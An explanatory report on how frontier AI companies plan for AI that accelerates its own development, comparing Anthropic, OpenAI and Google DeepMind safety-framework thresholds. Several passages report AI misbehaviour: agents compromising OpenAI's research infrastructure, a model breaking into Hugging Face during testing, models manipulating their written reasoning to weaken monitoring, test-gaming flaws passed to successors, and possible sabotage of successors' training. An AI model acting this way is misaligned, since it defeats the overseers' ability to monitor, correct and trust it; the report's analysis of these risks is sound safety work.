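# How AI companies plan for models that speed up their own development

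## What it means for AI to speed up AI development

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the engineering and research that go into building new AI models. Until recently, people did nearly all of it, but the leading companies now give a growing share of it to models they have already built. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, use AI agents to write code, run experiments and monitor training. AI agents are models that carry out a task on a computer, running programs and checking the results as they go. If the new models are better at AI R&D than the ones that helped build them, they can speed up the development of the next models even more.

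In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and predicted an "intelligence explosion" (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Leading AI developers have now published plans for the point at which AI sharply speeds up AI progress, including tests for whether that point is near and precautions for when it comes.

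### How companies build a frontier model, and which steps models now do

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Work on one begins well before the large training run that produces it. A researcher has an idea for an improvement, such as a different mix of training data. Engineers write the code to try it, and the team tests it on small models, where a failure wastes little computing power. Changes that improve the small models go into the main run, which occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months while staff watch for faults. The team then evaluates the finished model and uses what it learns in the next round. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) stresses that a failure at any of these steps can hold up the whole loop.

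OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a scheme from Epoch AI, a research institute, to see which steps of AI R&D the agents take on. The scheme has six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. In January 2026 most of the agents' output was code. By August every kind of work had grown, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the output.

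Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a similar pattern, in which Claude is strongest when someone else has set the goal. Claude writes most of the company's code, and it does very well on a test of making a small AI system's training code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These speedups depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so they do not carry over to real training, but they are useful for comparing models with each other and with a person.

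Claude can also design experiments when people supply the problem. In April 2026 Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents an open question in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was how much they closed the gap between the strong model's performance under weak supervision and its performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. But their method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen both the question and how to score it.

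The evidence on judgement is weaker. Anthropic's researchers selected 129 moments at which a colleague had taken a research session in an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which knew how each session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's choice 64% of the time. But on 127 moments where the human's next move was strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

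AI agents also cannot yet handle all of the execution. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures from November 2026 showing that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model.

### Researcher uplift, the rate of progress and recursive self-improvement

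People discussing these figures tend to conflate the claims that researchers get more done, that AI progresses faster, and that AI improves itself.

Researcher uplift is how many times more work a researcher gets done with AI than without it. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because people tend to overestimate such gains. Even if researchers did get four times as much done, models would not necessarily improve four times as fast. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind the growth in its own researchers' code and experiments, because AI research has many possible bottlenecks.

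The rate of progress is how fast the capabilities of new models improve. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined this over 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. A faster pace does not by itself show that AI is the cause, since a company can also buy more chips or hire more people. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used for training) did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration.

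Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building more capable successors, which then do the same. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) points out that some companies apply the term to any contribution by AI to the improvement of models, while others apply it only to a process that runs without people. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that developers have long used one generation of models to help write the code for the next, which meets the broader definition. Anthropic uses the stricter definition, and self-improvement of that kind has not happened.

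The strict sense is more useful, but it can mislead a company into waiting for full automation. Progress could become several times faster before then, while people still choose every research direction. In May, METR (2026) objected that the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, the company's periodic assessment of the dangers from all its models, did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

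Salvaggio is sceptical of the whole vocabulary, asks what the "self" in self-improvement is, and notes that METR's estimate came in the same month as Anthropic's share offering. Anthropic does have a commercial interest, and it also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

### Amdahl's law and the other limits

A rule from computing explains much of the gap between researcher uplift and the rate of progress. In the 1960s the computer architect Gene Amdahl asked how much faster a program would run if only part of it could be sped up. The answer, now known as Amdahl's law, applies to any process made of steps:

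speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 80 spent on coding and experiments and 20 on choosing directions and reviewing results. If AI makes coding and experiments ten times faster, they take 8 days instead of 80. The other work still takes 20 days, so the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. If AI did the coding and experiments instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so speeding up that part can't make the project more than 5 times faster.

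| Share of the work that AI speeds up (p) | That part 4 times faster | That part 10 times faster | Ceiling, however fast that part becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 2.5 times | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 3.1 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 3.9 times | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Once AI is fast, extending it to more of the work speeds up development more than making it faster still. If AI makes 80% of the work 10 times faster, the work as a whole goes 3.6 times faster. Making that 80% 100 times faster raises the overall speedup to only 4.8 times, while extending the original 10-fold speedup to 90% of the work raises it to 5.3 times.

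Anthropic has already run into the effect. Its agents produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, and its staff now come up with more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a larger share of its researchers' time. But p is not fixed, and each bottleneck that a company automates raises the ceiling on the overall speedup. Anthropic, for example, built an automated reviewer that reads every proposed code change before it goes in. In a test on past changes, the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's claude.ai website.

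Some slow steps would remain even if AI did all the human work. Every experiment uses chips, so an agent that proposes a hundred experiments a day adds little if the company has computing power for ten. Experiments also take time to run, however quickly an agent writes the code for them, and small tests do not always predict what happens at full scale. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he also observes that progress in algorithms has tended to go along with access to computing power. This makes some of the evidence for acceleration hard to interpret. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but its computing power had also grown a great deal over that period.

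It is uncertain how soon these limits will constrain progress. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Automated research could also ease the limit on computing power by finding ways to train equally good models with less of it.

### Three futures

Anthropic's June essay describes three ways this could go. In the first, the trend stalls. The steep curves of recent years may flatten, or more computing power and data may be unable to produce a great researcher's judgement, so that progress has to wait for a new idea. Shortages of chips or electricity could also stall the trend. Anthropic does not think this outcome likely, because none of the capabilities it can measure has levelled off yet.

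In the second future, gains compound under human direction. AI does most of the development work while people set the research agenda and judge the results, and a company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic believes development is probably heading this way. Amdahl's law still holds, so the pace depends on how well organisations find and remove their bottlenecks.

The third future is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. In the formula, p reaches 1 and human work no longer limits the speedup. The pace then depends on computing power and how efficiently models use it. People would mostly move into oversight and verification. Anthropic calls this future plausible but gives no date for it.

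The difference between the second and third futures depends largely on what researchers call taste, the sense of which problems matter and which results to trust. Sceptics think taste is most of what matters. Thickstun notes that earlier attempts to have models train and improve other models brought minor gains and no big creative leaps. Anthropic replies that leaps such as the Transformer, the design behind all current frontier models, come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It also argues that progress can accelerate without automating taste. The essay supposes that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If it is 5%, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 20 times, before accounting for limits on computing power.

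Others expect the third future sooner. Pachocki has a "strong expectation" that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) extrapolates from METR's findings to full self-improvement in perhaps less than a year. The post itself describes this extrapolation as naive.

### What the companies say they are trying to build

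OpenAI has set itself dates for building AI that can do AI research. In an October 2025 livestream, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it plausible that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. By "research intern" it means a system that does clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI met the goal by that definition, which still leaves a good deal for people to do. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks at which OpenAI's agents succeeded. The November figure of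 46% for shorter tasks without help is also consistent with agents that are capable but still need human direction.

OpenAI's 2028 goal is a different kind of system, one that would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI reports strong progress towards it. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but also that greatly accelerating the field in the short term may not be the right thing for researchers to do collectively.

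Anthropic's essay gives no target, and its timeline marks the stage at which agents build and train models themselves as "20XX?". Elon Musk has spoken more openly about Grok, the model family of his company xAI, saying in March 2026 that people were gradually getting "less and less in the loop" of its improvement. Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, propose a different aim in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. They want to build systems that are good at doing research with people, which they consider both safer and easier to achieve than systems that improve themselves.

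### Why a company would prepare

Most of the concern is about work that does not speed up along with the models. Safety tests take time to design, security takes time to build, and laws take longer than either. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months. Jack Clark of Anthropic told Axios in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* that the company wanted to give people "a sense of what's coming". Anthropic also plans to brief lawmakers.

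Safeguards inside the companies may fall behind too. To catch bad intentions early, OpenAI has relied heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less dependable, partly because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down and are getting better at manipulating what they do write. The risk is already real. In July 2026, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training.

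Errors could also pass from one model to the next. A model that helps to build its successor may write training data, grade the successor's answers and fix the code that trains it. If the model has a flaw, such as a habit of satisfying tests without doing the task, any of this work can pass the flaw on. The successor then helps to build another model, with fewer people looking at each step. Anthropic's essay warns that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could in this way become more frequent and less understood until people lose control. It also says that well-behaved models might instead find better methods of alignment (making AI act as people intend) than anyone has yet. OpenAI counts on something similar when it argues that an automated researcher can also do safety research. Neither company claims to know which effect would be stronger.

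Companies prepare mainly through safety frameworks, which are published policies on which model capabilities call for which precautions. Anthropic has the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. Each sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model could do serious harm without stronger precautions. The company tests its models against these thresholds, and when a model reaches or may have reached one, the framework calls for measures such as tighter security or limits on use. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI saw preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks, and began requiring staff to run it only in higher-security research environments.

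Thresholds for AI R&D are harder to apply, because they depend on how fast a whole company works as well as on what one model can do. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that the danger from automated R&D was low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

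## Anthropic's threshold: twice the expected rate of progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated R&D depends partly on what its models can do and partly on how fast AI is improving. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, applies the threshold to AI systems that could do or dramatically speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. Its examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now Anthropic assesses only AI R&D, because models are probably strongest there and their abilities are easier to assess than in other fields. It also reasons that faster AI development could quickly bring on the other dangers in the policy, such as models that help people make biological weapons.

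Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if it determines that at least one of two things is true:

- Its models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress has accelerated dramatically, for reasons that likely have to do with the automation of AI R&D.

The replacement test is hard to meet. A model that could do every junior researcher's job but no senior researcher's would not meet it, and neither would a model that could do all the work at ten times the cost of the staff. The acceleration test covers cases the replacement test misses, where a company still needs its researchers but its models may be improving much faster than its safeguards.

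### The conditions for dramatic acceleration

To find dramatic acceleration, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate at which AI's aggregate capabilities improve. Because expecting a doubling is enough, the company can act on a forecast instead of waiting for a full year of doubled progress. A leap in one skill, such as coding, is not enough by itself, because the threshold applies to aggregate capabilities. In practice, Anthropic tracks an index that combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model.

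The threshold applies to the rate of AI progress, so doubling researchers' productivity is not enough to meet it. Anthropic estimated that the fourfold gain in output its staff reported with Mythos Preview had less than doubled overall progress, as METR recalls in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1.

Progress must also be at least twice as fast as two baselines. One is the rate that Anthropic would expect today if AI contributed little to AI R&D. Anthropic has to estimate this rate because it does use AI. The other is the fastest rate of progress that Anthropic observed before AI contributed much. This rate is measured over at least three model generations, so one unusually good model in the past does not raise this baseline.

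The policy has no matching rule for how long the faster rate must last. In the September system card, Anthropic looked for a "sustained" doubling, but the threshold itself does not include the word "sustained". The required duration matters when progress comes in jumps. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimated that the arrival of Mythos Preview in April 2026 brought more than eight months of progress in two months. If eight months of progress arrive in two months and the old pace then returns for the other ten, the year contains 18 months' worth of progress, or 1.5 times the old rate. Anthropic interpreted the jump as a one-time event that raised the whole trend line, because the models that followed had improved at about the earlier pace.

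A doubling counts only if automation is a plausible cause of a substantial part of it, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. "Plausible" is a low standard of proof, which suits a question where the causes are hard to separate. But the policy sets no minimum for "substantial", and this judgement about cause can by itself decide whether a doubling counts. When Mythos Preview was above the earlier trend, Anthropic attributed the gains to factors other than AI-accelerated research.

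The last condition is that even greater acceleration "seems likely" if the trend continues. Anthropic wants to catch the case in which faster progress produces better models, which then speed up progress further. If AI tools doubled the pace of development but it then held steady, this condition would not be met.

### What doubling the rate requires

AI progress compounds, so doubling its rate takes more than doubling each year's gain. Anthropic gives an example in which the computing power used for training grows 3 times a year and algorithms become 3 times more efficient. Together these are worth a 9-fold increase in computing power, which Anthropic calls the "effective scaleup". To double the rate, a company must fit two years of this progress into one, which requires an effective scaleup of 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year, rather than 18.

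Most of the extra progress then has to come from algorithms. AI can suggest a better training method within days, but a company that wants more chips still has to wait for factories and power stations. If computing power keeps growing 3 times a year, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 81 ÷ 3 = 27 times. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, the company needs three years of ordinary algorithmic progress in one year.

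A logarithmic scale, on which growth rates add instead of multiplying, gives the general rule. Let c be the old yearly growth of computing power on that scale, and a the old yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, then:

required algorithmic growth = 2(c + a) − c = 2a + c

Algorithms have to double their own contribution and also supply the increase that would have come from doubling computing power's contribution. When c and a are equal, as in Anthropic's example, algorithms must contribute 3a. The next table keeps the target of 81 times and varies the growth of computing power.

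| Yearly growth of computing power | Algorithmic growth needed to reach 81 times | Multiple of the old algorithmic rate (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 times | 4 |
| 3 times, as before | 27 times | 3 |
| 9 times | 9 times | 2 |
| 27 times | 3 times | 1 |

In the last row, the whole doubling comes from buying chips, so it doesn't meet the threshold's condition about causes. The row above is harder to judge because half of the extra progress comes from chips and half from algorithms, and it is unclear whether half would be "substantial".

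The example suggests that a company could get a lot of help from AI and still fall well short of the threshold. Algorithmic progress would have to triple, and researchers would probably need to become more than three times as productive to achieve that, because computing power is limited and experiments take time. The figure of 81 is only an illustration, though. Anthropic does not give its estimate of the real baseline in the policy, so outsiders cannot work out the actual target.

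### How the definition changed from 2024 to 2026

The threshold dates from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect that October. A model could cross it by fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher, or by causing "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". For the second, Anthropic would look for whether the effective training compute of the world's most capable model grew as much in one year as it had in an average two years between early 2018 and early 2024.

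To find the average, Anthropic estimated that training compute had grown 4.2 times a year and that better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8. It added an informally estimated factor of 3 for improvements made after a model's main training run. The product is about 35 times a year. The square of 35 is 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. To reach 1,225 with computing power still growing 4.2 times a year, the other two factors combined would have had to rise from 8.4 to about 290 times a year, or 2.7 times their old rate on a logarithmic scale. So the conclusion that algorithms must improve nearly three times as fast does not depend on the round numbers in the newer example.

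In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold in two and gave each part its own precautions. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), from that May, defines "AI R&D-4" as the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's work and "AI R&D-5" as the ability to cause dramatic acceleration. The policy kept the figure of 1,000 times. It also committed Anthropic to treating a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show that the model fell sufficiently short of it.

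In its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported on February 10 that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. The company added that ruling out the threshold with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the entry-level threshold and used a single test for automated R&D. The policy was a complete rewrite that also dropped the company's unconditional commitment to hold back models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed once it determined that a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Under this wording, Anthropic no longer counted a doubtful case as a crossing by default.

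Removing the AI R&D-4 threshold had less practical effect than it might seem, though the timing gives some reason to suspect that Anthropic's models were about to reach it. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks from models pursuing their own goals. Anthropic had already promised to publish sabotage risk reports for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

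The February wording lasted less than six weeks. Readers pointed out that "two years of progress in one" could refer to AI capabilities or to the productivity of researchers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force from April 2, specified that it meant capabilities. It also brought back a replacement test, but for the entire research staff instead of an entry-level researcher, and changed the baseline from progress in 2018–2024 to the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions.

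In its log, Anthropic presented the April revision as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the policy's own changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold. The new baseline was certainly one of them. Anyone can try to estimate the old baseline, the average rate of progress for 2018–2024, because it is fixed. The new one is the rate at which AI would progress without help from AI, which changes over time and can't be observed, so it depends on Anthropic's own estimate.

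### Why steady progress does not count

The April baseline raised the question of whether the company would have crossed the threshold if progress were steady, or even slowing, but would have slowed far more without AI. In that case, the models would have dramatically accelerated progress compared with a world without AI.

In version 3.4, from July, Anthropic added the historical baseline, so progress must also be twice as fast as it has been in the past. The trend must now also seem likely to lead to greater acceleration, whereas in April it was enough that it "could lead to" it.

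Three invented cases show the effect. In each, the fastest historical rate is 9 times a year, and the conditions about causes and future acceleration are met.

| Yearly progress without AI | Actual yearly progress | Double the historical rate? | Double the rate without AI (April test)? | Both (July test)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times | No | Yes | No |
| 9 times | 81 times | Yes | Yes | Yes |
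| 27 times | 81 times | Yes | No | No |

The first row shows the case Anthropic had in mind in July. AI has doubled the rate of progress, since 3 × 3 is 9, but this only brings it back to its earlier level. In the third row, a surge in computing power would have sped up progress even without AI, and AI adds too little to double that faster rate. The July test is stricter than either comparison alone because progress must be twice as fast as the earlier rate or the rate without AI, whichever is higher.

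Anthropic justifies the change by the threshold's purpose, which is to detect "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". It admits that this has been hard to define in practice. If AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may well continue at the same pace, and there is no particular reason to expect runaway acceleration. For example, good ideas may be getting harder to find at about the rate that AI gets better at finding them.

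Dependence on a tool is also weak evidence of acceleration. A company that has reorganised its work around AI would slow down badly if it lost access, much as it would without the internet, and under the April wording this dependence could look like a dramatic speed-up. The historical baseline is also easier to check. If progress is no faster than before, Anthropic does not need to estimate what would have happened without AI.

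There is a good case against the July revision's exclusion, because some risks of automated research come from having models rather than people do the work, and have little to do with its speed. A model can pass its flaws on to its successor even if progress does not accelerate. Anthropic described a situation close to the excluded one in its September system card, which reported that its use of recent models had been "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress".

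The policy addresses part of this through a separate threshold for AI systems that a company relies on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly sabotage its work. Anthropic's main example is a model that could manipulate how its successors are trained. The company considers this threshold relevant to Mythos 5.1 and some earlier models, whatever the rate of progress. It therefore still examines heavy dependence on AI, but that dependence does not count towards the automated R&D threshold or trigger the stronger precautions attached to it.

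The bigger weakness is that the trigger may come late. In the first row of the table, if progress without AI stays at 3 times a year while the models get better, Anthropic would cross the line under the April test when AI made progress twice as fast as it would otherwise be. Under the July test, progress would have to reach 81 times a year. That is four years' progress at the rate without AI (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), so AI would have to make progress four times as fast.

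The slowdown that hides AI's contribution could also end suddenly. If it came from a chip shortage that then eased, progress without AI might recover from a factor of 3 a year to a factor of 9. With AI still doubling the rate, actual progress would rise from a factor of 9 a year to a factor of 81. The company would go from no visible acceleration to past the threshold without any change in its models, and it would have only as long to prepare as the shortage took to ease.

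Measurement adds a further delay. Anthropic acknowledges that its indicators lag and that it would struggle to detect very recent acceleration. METR had already recommended in May 2026 that the company report more leading indicators of AI progress. The word "expect" in the threshold could offset some of the lag, but only if Anthropic is willing to declare the threshold crossed based on a forecast.

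The July revision does not seem to have affected whether Anthropic met the threshold by August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic found AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. By that judgement, Anthropic would not have met the April test either. The margin may be small, though. METR estimated in October that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, which is close enough to the threshold for the details of the wording to matter.

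The July wording is a reasonable definition of runaway acceleration, but it works less well as a warning that leaves time to prepare. Anthropic seems to recognise this. In every version since February, it has said that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding precautions, may be sensible. AI R&D-4 was such a threshold, and Anthropic had not replaced it as of version 3.4.

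## The thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers

OpenAI has kept an earlier threshold of the kind that Anthropic dropped in February 2026. Its safety framework has two levels for AI self-improvement: High, which serves as advance notice, and Critical, at which OpenAI thinks people could lose control of the system. Google DeepMind has one level for accelerating AI research and another for automating it. Some other developers have published frameworks without any threshold for AI R&D. Companies define their thresholds by different measures, so a laboratory could be past one company's threshold and still far from another's.

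### OpenAI's High level: an assistant for every researcher

The April 15, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three areas in which models could cause severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The company previously treated self-improvement as part of a broader category called model autonomy, but made it a separate category because AI capabilities could accelerate in a way that is hard to track, with consequences that are hard to predict and perhaps irreversible.

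A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The threshold is based on how much the model helps researchers, so a model can reach it even if AI progress does not speed up. The model also doesn't need to be able to choose research directions, since an assistant works on what the researcher assigns. But it has to help the whole research staff, so a tool that greatly helps only one team does not qualify.

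OpenAI does not say how much the assistant in its threshold would increase a researcher's output. As a rough guide, a researcher and an equally productive assistant together produce twice as much as the researcher alone, and if the assistant is twice as productive, they produce three times as much. Counting output can mislead, though, because a good engineer also notices when an experiment makes no sense. A model that writes a lot of code without noticing such problems is not really equivalent to that engineer.

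In OpenAI's other two areas, a model at High could directly help someone do harm, for example by enabling a novice to make a known biological weapon. In self-improvement, High is more of a milestone, which OpenAI takes as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate. By then, OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need at Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review on the blog AI Lab Watch, found the level low enough for this purpose, since models below it "aren't scary in this category".

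High also differs from the "research intern" that OpenAI announced in September 2026. The company defined the intern by the tasks a system can do, whereas High depends on how much the system helps everyone. OpenAI could therefore have an intern that works well on some kinds of research before it has a model at High.

### OpenAI's Critical level: five times the pace of 2024

A model reaches Critical when it is capable of recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI R&D. Either of two indicators is enough. The leading indicator, which should appear before progress accelerates, is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is that the model causes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI gives the step from its model o1 to o3 as an example of a generation and four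 weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about 20 weeks for the same step in 2024.

A company could meet the lagging indicator without full automation, despite the label. By Amdahl's law, making 90% of the work ten times faster would be enough, so a company could reach Critical while people still choose every research direction.

OpenAI's threshold of fivefold progress is far higher than the doubling in Anthropic's. In Anthropic's example, an ordinary year brings a 9-fold gain, 3-fold from chips and 3-fold from algorithms. At five times that pace, a year's progress would be worth 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold. If computing power kept growing 3-fold a year, algorithms would have to make nine years of ordinary progress in one, compared with three years for a doubling. OpenAI requires the pace to last only several months, but even three months would contain more than two years of ordinary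 algorithmic progress.

The model also has to cause the improvement, so a company that progressed faster only because it bought more chips would not reach the Critical threshold. OpenAI does not specify how much of the speed-up must come from the model. This leaves the same room for judgement as Anthropic's condition, which requires that automation plausibly caused a "substantial" part of the speed-up.

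OpenAI plans to build "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, which would bring the company close to this level but not necessarily over it. A system as good as a capable human researcher would meet that goal without being superhuman. But OpenAI could run many copies of it at once, day and night, and together they might speed up progress enough to meet the lagging indicator.

### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026

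These definitions may soon change. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the framework. One reason was that an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The other was the evidence that Astra might have reached Critical for cyberattacks. Most of the framework dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI did not mention any change to the self-improvement levels, whose wording is newer.

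OpenAI does not seem to have published the rewritten framework yet. It was still working on a framework for its new training practices when it released *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on September 28. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, still used the High and Critical levels. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card's conclusion that GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first publicly released model to meet the High level for self-improvement.

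In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level. It had not done so when its *Path to Astra* declared on September 1 that Astra had reached Critical for cyberattacks. The document still linked to the 2025 framework. If the same happens with self-improvement, OpenAI will have to apply a definition it had meant to revisit first.

A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, also covers self-improvement. It explains how the company complies with AI laws in California and the European Union. The framework treats self-improvement as one source of "loss of control" and sets three tiers. A model in the middle tier has about as much impact as a human expert on complex, sustained tasks, and can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its reasoning. A model in the top tier surpasses the best experts on most complex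 projects and can work alone for long periods, and monitoring can no longer reliably show whether it is evading human control.

None of these tiers depends on how fast AI is progressing. A model that transformed AI research but was bad at hiding its actions would not clearly reach even the middle tier. The Preparedness Framework is still the more important of the two for this purpose, and OpenAI (2026) describes it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

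### Google DeepMind's levels for acceleration and automation

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 17, 2026) has two main thresholds for machine-learning R&D, its term for AI R&D. Google calls such thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

A model reaches Google's acceleration level if people have used it to accelerate AI development, "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". Like Anthropic, Google looks at the rate of progress instead of researchers' output. But it gives no figure for "substantially" and doesn't say which years set the historical rate or how long the faster pace must last. Two careful people could therefore disagree about whether a model had reached the level, even with the same data.

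Google's acceleration level also requires that the acceleration has already happened, whereas Anthropic's threshold allows a company to act when it expects a doubling. A model that nobody has used for AI research therefore cannot reach Google's level, however capable it is. Google partly compensates for this with "alert thresholds", which should warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

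Google looks at how models are used because it expects acceleration to come more from systems of models built into the way people work than from any model on its own. It also considers its own experience good evidence of how much a model can speed up AI research, because it does not expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into that research than it does. If its own researchers have not sped up much, others probably can't get much more out of the same model. With weapons or cyberattacks, by contrast, outsiders may try much harder than Google's testers to get dangerous help from a model, so the company has to allow for abilities its tests missed.

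A model reaches the automation level if it could do all the work of "any team of researchers" at Google focused on making AI more capable, at roughly the same total cost. "Any team" could mean that automating one team is enough, or that the model must be able to replace every such team. The second reading seems more likely, because Google is concerned that someone with a stolen copy of the model and enough computing power could quickly reach much more powerful capabilities.

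On that reading, Google's level resembles Anthropic's replacement test, but the two companies allow different costs. Anthropic's test allows a model to cost up to five times as much as the staff it replaces, so a model that could do all the research for three times the staff's cost would meet Anthropic's test but not Google's. Google also counts only teams that improve capabilities, while Anthropic counts all its research scientists and engineers. A model that could replace everyone except the safety researchers would therefore meet Google's test but not Anthropic's.

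### Why Google combines AI research with misalignment

Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that would be significant but not severe. For AI R&D and misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions), Google has one such level, covering stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if it can find and use relevant details about where it is running, and get around basic oversight, well enough that without further precautions Google cannot rule out the model "significantly undermining human control".

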